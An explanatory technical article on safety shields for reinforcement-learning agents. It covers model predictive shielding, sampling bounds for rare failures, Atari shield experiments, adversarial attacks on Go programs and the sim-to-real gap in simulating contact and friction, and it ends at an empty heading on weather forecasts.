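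Thomas and colleagues use H* to train a safe policy, not to build a shield. They give the agent a penalty C at every step after it enters an unsafe state, which it can never leave, and calculate how large C must be. An action that leads to a doomed state can earn the highest reward, r_max, for at most H* steps before the penalties begin. A safe action allows the agent to earn at least the lowest reward, r_min, forever. With a discount factor γ, the safe action always has the higher value if

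C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and the car's H* of 50, the penalty C must exceed 0.65 if the discount factor γ is 0.99, and 193 if γ is 0.9. The penalty must be larger when γ is lower because future penalties are discounted more.

A version of the theorem also holds for an imperfect model that predicts a set of possible next states. If the set always contains the true next state, the agent can assume the worst state in it at every step. An action is then certainly safe if its worst-case value is at least that of earning r_min forever. Far from the recorded data, the sets may have to be so large that no action passes this test.

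### Checking a single escape

In the car example, a search for any safe sequence is unnecessary, because braking is the best escape there is. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, builds a shield on this idea. Model predictive shielding checks only whether a fixed backup policy could still rescue the agent after its next action:

1. Simulate the agent's proposed action for one step.
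2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. Allow the proposed action if the backup policy reaches a state in which it can keep the agent safe forever, without passing through an unsafe state on the way.
4. Otherwise, take the backup policy's action.

For the car, the backup policy is to brake, and the car is safe forever once it has stopped in front of the wall. If it holds its speed for one more step, it travels 3 metres and then needs 75 metres to stop, so the shield allows that step if the wall is more than 78 metres away. The check takes 51 simulated steps, while a full search may need 7 × 10^23 sequences.

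Bastani proves by induction that this shield keeps the agent safe forever. The agent starts in a state where the backup policy is known to work. If the shield allows the agent's action, the simulation has shown that the backup policy also works from the next state. If the shield rejects the action, the agent follows the backup policy, which has already been checked from the current state. In both cases, the backup policy still works at the next step. The proof succeeds where bounded safety fails because the shield only accepts simulations in which the backup policy reaches a permanently safe state. If a simulation takes too long, the shield can safely stop it and use the backup policy.

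The proof assumes that the simulator is exact, the environment has no randomness and the robot knows where the obstacles are. It also needs a set of states from which the backup policy keeps the robot safe forever. Bastani builds this set from resting positions, such as a walking robot standing upright or a quadcopter hovering. Some resting positions are stable, like that of a parked car, but a pole balanced on a cart falls over at the slightest push. For unstable systems, Bastani adds a controller that corrects small deviations and computes a region where the controller is certain to succeed. This computation requires the equations of motion to be polynomials. For other equations, Bastani uses polynomial approximations and gives up the formal guarantee, though he expects safety to hold in practice because the approximations are very accurate.

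The policy that brings the agent back to a resting position can be any program, including a neural network trained for the purpose. The policy doesn't have to be reliable, because the shield simulates the whole recovery before relying on it. A poor recovery policy makes the shield intervene more often without making it less safe.

The shield checks only one escape, so it can restrict the car even when another escape exists. On a road with a second lane, a car 60 metres from the wall might still be able to steer around it. A full search could find that manoeuvre, but the braking check fails at that distance, so the shield would have slowed the car well before then. The method also needs a resting position that is safe. A car that stops on a railway crossing isn't safe, and an aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its backup policy would have to be something like flying in a circle.

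### Planning a better recovery

A backup policy that always brakes can keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) adds a short search to reduce this problem. When the agent's action fails the check, a planner looks for a sequence of n actions in which the backup policy could rescue the agent from every state along the way. Among such sequences, it tries to find the one with the highest reward over n steps plus the agent's learned estimate of the reward after that. If the planner finds no such sequence, the shield uses the backup policy.

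Safety still depends only on the backup check, so an incomplete search reduces reward without making the agent less safe. A short planning horizon is therefore acceptable here, whereas it can cause a crash in a shield that relies only on bounded safety.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove a bound on recovery regret, the expected loss of reward from taking the shield's action instead of the best possible one. The loss is averaged over the states the agent visits and counted only where the shield intervenes. If the learned estimate of later reward is wrong by at most B, the planner may undervalue the best sequence by up to B and overvalue its own choice by up to B. Both errors arise n steps ahead, so discounting multiplies them by γ^n. The regret is therefore at most 2Bγ^n, plus a planning error that goes to zero as the planner samples more sequences.

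The bound falls exponentially with n, but slowly if γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, planning five steps ahead reduces the bound by only 5%, so a planner that looks only a few steps ahead depends heavily on a good estimate of later reward. The planner also cannot use a manoeuvre that passes through a state from which the backup policy would fail, however far ahead it searches.

The paper tests the method with n = 5 on 13 simulated tasks, eight of which have moving obstacles. It reports that its shield intervened 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding and that the agents' returns were 29% higher. The 76% agrees with the results for the eight moving-obstacle tasks, which average about 21 interventions per episode, compared with 90 for ordinary shielding, although the paper's text gives these averages as 24.7 and 124.1. A simple average of the 13 returns gives an advantage of about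 40%, so the 29% must come from a different way of averaging.

The gain varied widely between tasks. With stationary obstacles, neither shield had to intervene after training. In the hardest task, the goal lay inside two thick rotating walls, each with a small gap. For one type of simulated vehicle, ordinary model predictive shielding intervened 240 times per episode and usually pushed the agent back from the first gap. The planner reduced this to 24 interventions, and the agent's return rose from −0.9 to 13.0. In a task with obstacles moving in small circles, the planner only reduced interventions from 145 to 105 for the other type of vehicle.

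When the shield intervened, planning took 0.4 seconds per step on average, four times as long as the car has for each decision. The program was unoptimised Python running on a single processor core, so a faster version is possible. But Banerjee and colleagues found that the work needed grew roughly exponentially as they increased the depth from two steps to nine. In their hardest task, planning five steps ahead did much better than planning one, but planning nine steps ahead led to the same final performance as five.

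### Working out the safe states in advance

If the doomed states are already known, a shield has to simulate only one step. On the straight road, the car can stop in time if its distance from the wall in metres is greater than v²/12, where v is its speed in metres per second. The shield can calculate the car's next speed and distance and check whether they meet this condition.

Most systems have no such formula, so engineers compute the set of safe states numerically. One method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, finds every state from which some choice of actions can keep the system safe. Goodall (2026) notes in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* that the computation this method requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values for each variable, the car's speed and distance give a grid of 10,000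 states. A drone needs about twelve variables for its position, orientation and motion, which gives 10^24 states, slightly more than the number of sequences in the car's full search.

With precomputation, the amount of computation therefore grows with the number of states instead of the horizon. This works well for the hot-water tank in Alshiekh and colleagues' example, which has 602 states, but less well when the surroundings change. Bastani points out that if a robot must handle new arrangements of obstacles, its state has to include those obstacles. Each additional car on the road adds at least a position and a speed, which multiplies the number of states in the grid by another 10,000.

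The two approaches can be combined. Goodall computes only a small safe region around a resting point, using a simple controller as the backup policy. Simulating a recovery then shows whether the agent could return to that region from further away. The region can be much smaller than the full set of safe states because the lookahead can identify safe states outside it.

### Estimating the danger beyond the last step

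A safety critic learns to estimate the danger beyond the simulated steps. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), the robot with a two-step horizon can avoid the conveyor belt if a critic has learned that the belt's squares are dangerous. The shield simulates two steps as before, then adds the critic's estimate for the last simulated state.

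A perfect critic would make a longer horizon unnecessary, because it would recognise every doomed state. An imperfect one can still benefit from lookahead. The car that is 49 metres from the wall at 30 m/s may, after two seconds of simulated braking, be one metre away at 18 m/s, which is easier to recognise as doomed. But the critic has to learn from simulated or real examples of what follows such states. If its training never included a fall from the belt, its estimate for the belt may be badly wrong. The method therefore lacks the guarantee provided by a backup policy that ends in a known safe state.

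### Sampling in a random environment

If the road's grip varies, braking from the same state sometimes stops the car in time and sometimes doesn't. A shield can then simulate a policy many times and count how often the car stays safe. The policy may be the agent's own, or the agent's next action followed by braking.

Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how many traces this takes. Let p be the true probability that a trace of H steps is safe, and let p̂ be the share of safe traces among m independent ones. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that p̂ differs from p by ε or more. It follows from four steps:

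1. For any positive number s, p̂ exceeds p by at least ε exactly when e^(sm(p̂ − p)) is at least e^(smε). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the average of the first quantity divided by the second.
2. Because the traces are independent, that average is a product of m factors, one for each trace. Each factor is at most e^(s²/8), because a trace counts as either 0 or 1.
3. The probability is therefore at most e^(ms²/8 − smε). This is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2mε²).
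4. The same limit applies to estimates that are too low, so the probability of an error in either direction is at most 2e^(−2mε²).

To keep this probability below δ, the shield needs

m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For an accuracy of five percentage points and a 1% chance of a larger error, the shield needs 1,060 traces. The horizon doesn't appear in the formula because each trace counts as one result, safe or unsafe, however long it is. A 500-step trace takes ten times as long to simulate as a 50-step trace, but the number of traces needed is the same.

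If the simulator is inexact, the accuracy it needs depends on the horizon H. Goodall and Belardinelli prove a similar result for a learned simulator whose predicted probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most ε/H at every step. The check then needs four times as many traces, or about 4,200 in this example, and this number still doesn't depend on H. For a total error of five percentage points over 50 steps, each step may contribute at most a tenth of a percentage point.

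### Why sampling can't certify very rare disasters

A safety estimate accurate to within five percentage points is too coarse if the permitted risk is only 1%. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli allow for sampling error by requiring the estimated safety to exceed the required level by ε. With a permitted risk of 1% and an ε of 5%, 104% of the sampled traces would have to be safe, so the shield would block every action. Lowering the threshold by ε instead would allow some actions that are too dangerous. The strict rule can allow an action only if ε is no larger than the permitted risk.

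The second column of the table gives the number of traces if the two are equal and δ is 1%. The strict rule then allows an action only if every trace is safe. A more direct calculation for this case gives the smaller numbers in the last column. If the true risk is r, the probability that m traces are all safe is (1 − r)^m, which must be at most 1%.

| Permitted risk | Traces by Hoeffding's inequality | Traces by the direct calculation |
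|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 265 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 26,500 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.6 million | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | 2.6 × 10^12 | 4.6 million |

Hoeffding's inequality greatly overestimates the number of traces needed for rare events, but the direct calculation still requires 4.6 million traces for a risk of one in a million, and the car needs a new answer ten times a second. An engineer who knows what causes a rare accident can simulate those causes more often and adjust the result to account for it, but can't see the causes in a black-box simulator.

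The requirement is stricter still because risks accumulate over successive actions. Heck and colleagues show that a shield which limits the risk of each action separately may not limit the total. Suppose the total risk must stay below 10%, and two successive actions each carry a 6% risk. Each is below the limit, but together they carry a risk of almost 12%. The second is acceptable only if the agent didn't take the first, so the shield needs a record of what has happened. One of their shields keeps a running total of the risk taken and allows only the safest actions once the total passes the limit. In their experiments, this shield blocked only a few actions, which were clearly dangerous, but its safety guarantee is weak.

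Goodall's proof accounts for accumulating risk more simply, by dividing the permitted risk among all the steps. At ten decisions a second, an hour's drive has 36,000 steps. To keep the total risk below one in a million, each step must contribute less than 3 in 100 billion. By the direct calculation, the shield would need about 170 billion safe traces for every decision, or about 1.7 trillion every second.

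Goodall calculates the uncertainty with a formula instead of sampling. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of error to each prediction, learns how the system moves. The shield uses this model to calculate a region that contains the system's future state with a chosen probability, such as 99.99%. The shield allows the agent's action if this whole region stays safe under the backup policy and ends inside the precomputed safe set. A higher probability makes the region larger but requires no extra computation.

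This method assumes that the system moves smoothly, that random disturbances stay within known limits and that the model's margins of error are correct. Nobody can test those margins by counting failures when the probabilities are as small as 3 in 100 billion. That figure comes from the assumed shape of the probability distribution, so a mechanical fault that the model doesn't represent could make the true risk far higher.

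## Experiments with an exact emulator

An Atari shield's predictions are perfect because the emulator it runs is the game itself. If the agent is still harmed, the cause must be a short horizon, an incomplete search or a wrong safety label. The Atari study by Giacobbe, Hasanbeig, Kroening and Wijk therefore tests the limit set by the computation needed for search separately from the one set by missing simulators. It tests trained agents first without a shield and then with one that looks five steps ahead.

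The study has a full version and a shorter conference version, and some of their counts differ.

| | Full version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety properties | 43 | 42 |
| Games | 30 | 31 |
| Types of trained agent | 7 | 6 |
| Properties that every agent violates | 24 | 24 |
| Properties that every agent satisfies | 4 | 4 |
| Types of agent tested with the shield | 2 | 6 |

### How the study labels danger

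The simplest labels use the life counter, which the emulator reports for games that have one. A state is unsafe if the counter has dropped since the previous state.

Other labels use the score. In Boxing, the opponent wins by a knockout after landing 100 hits. The agent loses a point each time it is hit and at no other time, so the program adds up the lost points and labels the state unsafe when the total reaches 100.

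The remaining labels come from the screen. In Assault, an overheated gun brings the same penalty as any other death, so lives and score can't show whether the gun overheated. The program instead checks for pixels of certain colours in certain places, and in some games it follows objects across the screen. These labels took the most work and were the most prone to mistakes.

Giacobbe and colleagues label some of the properties "shallow" or "minimal". A property is shallow if they expected a shield to enforce it by looking at most ten frames ahead. It is minimal if an agent must satisfy it to reach 10% of a human player's score. The conference version instead defines a minimal property as one that an agent acting at random satisfies more than half the time.

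The conference poster by Giacobbe and colleagues lists four shallow properties, which concern overheating in Assault, leaving the court in the basketball game Double Dunk, fuel in the space game Gravitar, and surfacing too early in the submarine game Seaquest. The minimal properties include not losing the match in Boxing. Most of the other properties are harder, such as never running out of oxygen in Seaquest. A deep submarine must start to rise well before its oxygen runs out, so a shield with a short horizon would detect the problem too late.

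### What trained agents do without a shield

The full version tests seven types of agent against 43 properties, which makes 301 analyses. Each analysis follows an agent from 30 starting states to the end of the game, and the agent satisfies the property only if all 30 traces are safe. Agents satisfied the property in 72 of the 301 analyses, or 24%.

All seven agents satisfied four of the properties, three of which were minimal. Those four account for 28 of the 72 successes. All seven agents failed another 24 properties. On the remaining 15, the agents succeeded in 44 of 105 analyses, so the training method made a difference there. Two agents trained with the same algorithm but different software also differed noticeably in safety. Giacobbe and colleagues conclude that safety depends on poorly understood details of training.

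A rule's difficulty for human players poorly predicted whether agents would follow it. Giacobbe and colleagues report that some agents satisfied "don't die", which people find hard, while many agents broke rules that require no foresight, such as staying in bounds.

Most analyses ended with either 30 safe traces or none. An agent that broke a rule usually broke it from every starting state, which suggests consistent behavior more than chance. The study's conclusion describes the agents as safe most of the time, with relatively rare violations. This fits the results only if "most of the time" refers to moments within a game, because one unsafe state makes the whole trace unsafe.

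This standard is severe for some rules. Many Atari games end only when the player has no lives left, so under the rule "do not lose a life", an agent that first loses a life after an hour and one that loses a life in the first second both fail.

Agents that earned more reward also tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69, which means that about half of the variation in safety goes along with variation in reward. This may simply reflect skill, since an agent that plays a game well will tend to score more and crash less. But when Giacobbe and colleagues added the shield, the agents' rewards rose only marginally. They suggest that training leaves the violations in place because an agent that learns from reward has little to gain by removing them.

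### How the shield searches

The conference version says every trace from an action must be safe, but its poster and a talk by He and colleagues follow the formal definition, which requires only one safe trace. The stricter rule would also require more computation, because the shield would have to check every trace that begins with an action before approving it, rather than stopping at the first safe one.

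The shield simulates the agent's policy first and explores other actions only if that path reaches an unsafe state. The agent's neural network scores every available action, so the shield can then pick the highest-scoring one that starts a safe trace.

Simulating the agent's own path five steps ahead takes five simulated steps, while a full search with 18 possible inputs at each step takes about two million. At the platform's top speed of 6,000 frames a second, with one frame per step, the full search takes more than five minutes for a single decision.

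The shield also stores unsafe paths from one decision to the next. Suppose it finds that "up, up, up" moves the bird in Freeway into a car. If the bird then moves up once, the shield already has the result for "up, up" from the new position. The stored result stays valid because the game isn't random, so the same inputs always lead to the same collision.

Memory saves the most work when the agent can no longer avoid a collision. If every five-step path from the current state ends in a collision, then whichever action the agent takes, every path from the next state ends in one within four steps, and the shield needs no new search to establish this.

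In most states the agent's own path is safe, or a short search finds another path that is. Giacobbe and colleagues nevertheless measured exponential growth in the shield's computation as the horizon lengthened. A few long searches can produce this growth. If one decision in a thousand requires a full search, the shield simulates an average of about 2,000 steps per decision at a horizon of five steps, 400 times as many as following the agent's own path requires. At a horizon of six steps, the average is about 36,000.

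Many of these long searches are also useless. The search covers the whole tree only if it finds no safe trace for at least some of the actions. If it finds none for any action, the agent does what it would have done without searching. Stopping such a search early would not make the agent less safe, but nobody can tell beforehand which searches will find nothing.

### Results with a five-step horizon

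The full version reports the shield's effect on a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action, and an implicit quantile network (IQN), which estimates the whole distribution of possible future rewards. With a horizon of five, both types of agent satisfied all the shallow properties from all 30 starting states without further training.

The conference version reports the same success for all six of its agent types. In the poster's chart, the share of safe traces for the four shallow properties ranged from under 15% to over 85% without the shield and was 100% for all four with it. The shield also fixed violations of some difficult properties that agents already satisfied from most, but not all, starting states.

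For most of the other properties, the shield made no measurable difference. With or without it, DQN had no safe traces on 26 of the 43 properties, and IQN had none on 21. In the conference version, 24 properties were not satisfied by any agent before shielding, and 22 still were not afterwards.

The shield succeeded on the shallow properties, but there were only four of them, and Giacobbe and colleagues had classed them as shallow because they expected the danger to lie a few frames ahead. The result confirms that a short search removes dangers that develop quickly. It also shows that trained agents that otherwise play well still make these easily avoided mistakes, so a shield that needs little computation is worth having.

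The zeros are harder to interpret, because the share of safe traces can stay at zero even when the shield prevents some violations. Suppose a game contains 50 dangerous moments and the agent has a 20% chance of failing at each. Its chance of a completely safe game is about 1 in 70,000. A shield that halves the failure rate raises this chance to only 0.5%, so a test of 30 games would probably still find no safe trace. A count of violations per game would show the difference. For the 26 and 21 properties at zero, the shield may therefore have prevented some violations, but not enough to keep the agent safe for a whole game.

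### Steps, frames and the Bowling example

Bounded safety is defined in steps, while the study describes shallow properties and the Bowling example in frames. The two units are the same only if the agent chooses a new input at every frame. Atari agents commonly hold each input for four frames, in which case five steps cover 20 frames (a third of a second of play) instead of five (a twelfth of a second).

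If a step is one frame, the shield enforced the shallow properties by looking ahead only five frames, half of the ten allowed for in their definition. If a step is four frames, it looked ahead twenty frames, twice as many as it should have needed.

This does not change the conclusion about Bowling. The study's example is the property "no-hit", which is violated when a throw misses all the pins. A shield would need to look hundreds of frames ahead to prevent a violation. If each step lasts four frames, 200 frames contain 50 decisions. With 18 inputs, there are about 6 × 10^62 possible sequences. Even with two inputs, there are about 1.1 × 10^15, which would take 13 days to check at a billion sequences a second.

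A rule that needs a long horizon to check can still be easy to satisfy. The poster's chart lists "no-hit" among the minimal properties, with 100% safe traces, although a property of the same name also appears in its list of harder ones. An agent can easily learn to hit at least one pin. The rule is hard to check by lookahead because the harm comes long after the decision that caused it.

Bowling also shows how a different kind of check could avoid the exponential search. If the outcome is settled once the ball leaves the player's hand, the later inputs don't matter and the shield doesn't need to try their combinations. It could simulate each possible throw once and let the ball roll to the end. A roll of 300 frames takes a twentieth of a second to simulate at the emulator's top speed. But someone would have to specify that only the throw matters, because a black-box simulator doesn't provide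 that information.

### What the test conditions leave out

Only the 30 starting states vary in the study, and everything after them is predictable. The console's emulator fills its memory with random values when it starts, but a tester can fix the seed for those values. Auditing the 30 traces therefore fully covers those 30 starting states. If the starting states were a random sample from a much larger set, 30 safe traces would rule out only failure rates above about 10%, with 95% confidence.

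Researchers have other ways of adding variation to Atari games, and each would change the shield's task:

- Human starts replay the recorded inputs of a human player before the agent takes over. This changes only the starting state, so the shield would work exactly as before.
- Random frame skips hold each input for three, four or five frames with equal probability. An agent's first ten decisions can then lead to 59,049 different traces, and a complete check of the agent would have to follow them all.
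- Sticky actions, often with a 25% chance of a repeat at each frame, set no upper limit on the number of repeats, so no finite list contains every possible trace.

With 18 inputs, random frame skips increase the full tree for a five-step search from 1.9 million leaves to 459 million. They would also make the shield's memory less useful, because a path remembered as unsafe might be safe when the emulator holds an input for one frame less. The study's results therefore apply to an exact simulator of a deterministic environment.

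The study also adds the shield only to agents that have finished training. It doesn't show whether a shield could prevent accidents while an agent is still learning, when it makes most of its mistakes. Shielding during training would also take more computation, because an inexperienced agent's own path is often unsafe and the shield would have to search more often. Later Atari shields that replace the emulator with a learned simulator do operate during training.

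### Planners that look further ahead

Programs that play games for a high score have used exact copies of the games to look much further ahead than five steps, by leaving out most of the tree. *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time* (2018) tests a family of these planners, iterated width search, on Atari games. The basic version describes each screen by a large set of simple features, such as whether a certain colour appears in a certain place. It drops any simulated state whose features have all appeared earlier in the search, so it never keeps more states than there are features, however far ahead it looks.

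Extra computing time helped much more in some games than in others. In the tank game Battle Zone, a variant that explores one trace at a time scored 39,600 points with half a second of computing per decision and 414,000 with 32 seconds, compared with 37,800 for a human player. In Bowling, its score fell from 47.6 to 45.8 with the same increase in computing time. The human scored 154.8, and no planner in the comparison scored above 69. The long delay between throw and result, which makes the five-step shield fail, probably hurts these planners too.

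Pruning the tree this way is risky in a safety check because a shield might miss the only safe route. In Freeway, a simulated state may have the bird in a lane it has already visited and each car in a place where some car has already been. The planner drops this state because none of its features is new, even if this combination of positions is the only one with a gap in the traffic. The risk is smaller when planning for a high score, since the planner can usually find another good route.

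Learned components can also guide the search. *Width-based Lookaheads with Learnt Base Policies and Heuristics Over the Atari-2600 Benchmark* (2021) combines iterated width search with a learned policy that suggests actions to simulate and a learned heuristic that estimates how good a state is. Bowling scores in its comparison of methods range from 26 to 161, so at least one method can play the game reasonably well.

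AlphaZero plays chess and Go, where the rules of the game serve as an exact simulator, and uses a learned neural network to guide its search. The network identifies promising moves and estimates who is likely to win from a given position, so the search can stop many moves before the end of the game and use that estimate in place of the remaining moves. A safety critic lets a shield stop its search early in the same way. Programs with this design became far stronger than any human player while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations.

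### Why strong play is not a worst-case guarantee

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, also combines a neural network with search, but it can still miss an opponent's winning strategy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports training a second program solely to beat it, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 99% of its games when KataGo played without search, and more than 97% when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

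The attacker won by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo evaluated incorrectly, though even amateurs could beat the attacker. The same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it. Training KataGo against the attack didn't remove the underlying weakness.

KataGo failed because of its search, not its simulator, since the rules of Go are simple and exact. The search relied on learned judgements about which moves to explore and which positions were good, and those judgements were wrong in situations that rarely arise in ordinary play. A shield that uses a learned safety critic to shorten its search could fail for the same reason. An exhaustive search over H steps can't miss a safe trace within its horizon, so it can satisfy bounded safety, but being exhaustive is also why it takes so much computation.

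Attacks of this kind can reveal a weakness but can't prove that none exists. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) explains that a successful attacker gives a lower bound on a program's exploitability, which is how much it can lose, compared with ideal play, against the opponent best able to beat it. If an attacker wins 97% of its games, the weakness is at least that serious, but a better attacker might succeed even where all others have failed. The same limit applies to the Atari audit, where one unsafe trace proves that an agent violates a property, but 30 safe traces prove nothing about a 31st starting state.

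Go is a harsher test than most Atari games in one respect, because an opponent can search for the program's blind spots and exploit them in every game. In Freeway, the cars follow a fixed pattern regardless of the agent's weaknesses. A learned critic with a rare blind spot might therefore protect an agent for a long time in a game like Freeway, but that record would be weak evidence of how the critic would perform against an opponent looking for that blind spot.

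## Measurements of physics simulators against the real world

An Atari emulator gives a shield both the rules of the game and the exact contents of the console's memory. For a robot arm or a car, engineers have to supply these themselves, from measurements and the laws of physics. An exact simulator of a physical scene would need:

- the full current state, including hidden conditions such as the charge of a battery;
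- the right laws of motion, with the right value for every mass, friction coefficient and other parameter;
- a model of what the people in the scene will do;
- enough speed to simulate the future before the agent has to act.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, conclude from a survey of the field that no simulator is perfect. They describe the sim-to-real gap as many smaller gaps. For example, a robot's motors weaken when the battery voltage drops, and the voltage depends on the battery's load, temperature and age. Simulators rarely model this. They usually treat the robot's parts as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend, vibrate and wear out. The electronics that drive a real motor add a delay of hundreds of microseconds, which simulations leave out. Simulated people are typically simple figures that follow preset movements and react to the robot in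 basic ways.

Speed is less of a problem for a single trace. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) reports that a modern processor needs only a few microseconds to compute the acceleration of a humanoid robot with 36 degrees of freedom when it touches nothing. A five-second lookahead in one-millisecond steps takes 5,000 steps, or 25 milliseconds of computing at five microseconds each. That is fast enough for an agent that decides ten times a second. But robots usually touch things, and contact is much harder to simulate.

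### Two thousand repeats of one push

Pushing a block across a table is one of the simplest tasks that involve contact. In *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed*, Yu, Bauza and colleagues (2016) recorded about 6,000 pushes for each combination of 11 steel shapes and four surfaces. The surfaces were plywood, rubbery polyurethane and two hard plastics, ABS and Delrin. An industrial robot arm pushed the shapes with a steel rod and reported the rod's position to within 0.1 mm. Cameras tracked each shape to within half a millimetre and half a degree.

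Yu and colleagues also repeated one push 2,000 times on each surface. The rod pushed a square block 15 cm at 20 mm/s, which took 7.5 seconds. It pressed halfway between the centre and the edge of one side, so the block turned as it slid. They then calculated the block's movement with a 1992 simulator that uses standard friction formulas. The last column of the table gives the distance between the predicted end position and the average real one.

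| Surface | Spread of end positions (standard deviation) | Spread of final angles (standard deviation) | Simulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 5.5 mm | 3.2° | 31 mm |
| Delrin | 3.4 mm | 1.3° | 47 mm |
| Plywood | 8.1 mm | 4.2° | 6 mm |
| Polyurethane | 11.7 mm | 4.5° | 13 mm |

The simulator predicts the same path on all four surfaces, because in its equations more friction under the block increases the force the rod must apply but doesn't change how the block moves. The real block followed different paths, and the simulator was furthest off on Delrin, where the pushes were most repeatable. Its error there was about 14 times the standard deviation between repeats, so a safety margin that allowed only for that spread would be far too small.

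The end positions didn't form a bell curve either. On ABS they fell into at least three clusters, so an average with a margin of error would describe them poorly.

Yu and colleagues also measured the coefficient of friction, the ratio of the friction force to the force pressing the surfaces together. Most simulators treat this coefficient as constant for each pair of materials. Sliding the block along the same line 100 times lowered the coefficient by 2% on polyurethane and by 22% on Delrin. On polyurethane, it also rose from roughly 0.3 to about 1.0 as speed increased, and friction was about 1.5 times as strong in some directions as in others.

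### How much of the spread is chance

Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, traced much of the apparent randomness to how the robot reset the block between pushes. The robot dragged the block back to roughly the middle of the surface but didn't restore its original orientation, so the next push was the same relative to the block but crossed the surface in a different direction. If friction depends on direction, as it can on the fibres of plywood, the block will take a different path.

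Ma and Rodriguez fitted a curve that predicts the result of each push from the block's starting orientation. On polyurethane, this reduced the typical error from 11.4 mm to 1.6 mm along the axis on which the block moved furthest. On plywood, the error fell from 8.6 mm to 3.4 mm. The curve helped less on the hard plastics, and on Delrin it didn't improve the prediction of the block's rotation at all. They attribute the remaining variation to wear and to unevenness in the surfaces.

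The full state of this small scene therefore includes the direction of the surface's texture and how much each part has been rubbed. A simulator without that information can only model predictable differences as random. An engineer could measure these properties for one table in a factory, but a household robot would have to measure them for every table it encounters, and the values would change as the surfaces wore down.

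Some pushes are also more predictable than others. In *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing*, Bauza and Rodriguez (2017) tested 1 cm pushes at 11 points along the block's side and 31 angles, repeating each push 100 times. Some pushes brought the block to nearly the same place every time, while others produced results that were widely scattered or fell into separate groups. In the model they fitted to pushing data, the random variation was between 10% and 40% of the expected movement. Part of this variation may again come from the direction of the texture, which their model doesn't include. These results suggest that a shield's predictions will be more reliable for some actions than for others, so it matters which actions the agent may choose from.

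### How simulators calculate contact

Le Lidec and colleagues set out three rules that physicists commonly use for contact between rigid objects:

1. Objects can push each other apart but can't pull each other together, and the force disappears when they separate.
2. The friction force can't exceed the coefficient of friction times the force that presses the objects together.
3. When objects slide, friction acts in the direction that removes the most energy, which is directly against the sliding.

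Each point of contact can stick, slide or separate, and what happens at one point affects the others. With ten points of contact, as when a robot hand holds a tool, there are 59,049 combinations. Simulators solve a set of equations for all the points together instead of trying every combination, and most simulators relax at least one of the rules of contact to make the equations easier to solve.

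Le Lidec and colleagues rebuilt the main methods in a single program to compare them fairly. They first simulated a cube sliding across a flat surface, for which a formula gives the exact answer. One common simplification, limiting friction by a pyramid instead of a round cone, pushed the cube off its straight path. Another made the cube bounce as it slid. The method from RaiSim, a simulator for walking robots, stopped the bouncing but removed too little energy. Only a method that kept all three rules matched the formula closely.

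But that method ran out of time before reaching a solution for a 1,000 kg cube stacked on a one-gram cube. Other methods handled the stacked cubes but either relaxed the rules or needed more computation per attempt.

The differences between methods mattered only in some conditions when Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot that had to walk at a set speed. On flat ground with good grip, the choice of method hardly affected the robot's speed. On slippery ground with bumps of about 10 cm, the robot's speed soon differed clearly between methods. They conclude that no existing method is fully satisfactory, since each gives up some accuracy, robustness or computing speed. All these tests were simulated, so they measure how well each method follows the rules of rigid contact. Real materials also deform, which adds further error.

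Contact equations can have several solutions, so even a perfect solver may have no single answer to find. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) examines such cases, in which the solver's design determines which solution the simulator uses. For example, when a heavy table stands on four legs, the rules for rigid objects fix the total force on the floor but allow infinitely many ways to divide it among the legs. The table stands still in all of them, but if someone starts to drag it, the friction at each leg depends on how the weight is divided.

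### How small errors grow

In many systems, small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. If an error doubles every T seconds, a starting error e reaches a tolerable limit E after

t = T × log₂(E/e).

Suppose errors double every half second and the agent can tolerate an error of 10 cm. A starting error of 1 mm can grow by a factor of 100 before it reaches that limit, which takes about 6.6 doublings.

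| Starting error | Time until the error reaches 10 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 3.3 seconds |
| 1 micrometre | 8.3 seconds |
| 1 nanometre | 13.3 seconds |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the prediction by only five seconds. To predict 30 seconds ahead, the starting error would have to be about 20,000 times smaller than a proton.

A row of billiard balls shows how contact causes this growth. Suppose the balls are 6 cm wide, and each rolls 60 cm before it hits the next one. If a ball arrives 1 mm off line, the ball it hits leaves at the wrong angle and is about 1 cm off line when it reaches the next. Each collision multiplies the error by about ten, which is the distance rolled divided by the width of a ball. After two collisions the error is 10 cm, and the ball misses the next one. With a starting error of one micrometre, this happens after five collisions. Measuring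 the starting position a thousand times more precisely therefore extends the prediction by three collisions.

Other systems are far less sensitive to small errors. If a car's brakes are 1% weaker than expected, its stopping distance rises by about 1%, which is less than a metre for the car in the earlier example that needs 75 metres to stop. A simple physics program can predict braking on a clear, dry road over the whole horizon, but not where the pieces of a broken windscreen will land.

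### The limit of weather forecasts

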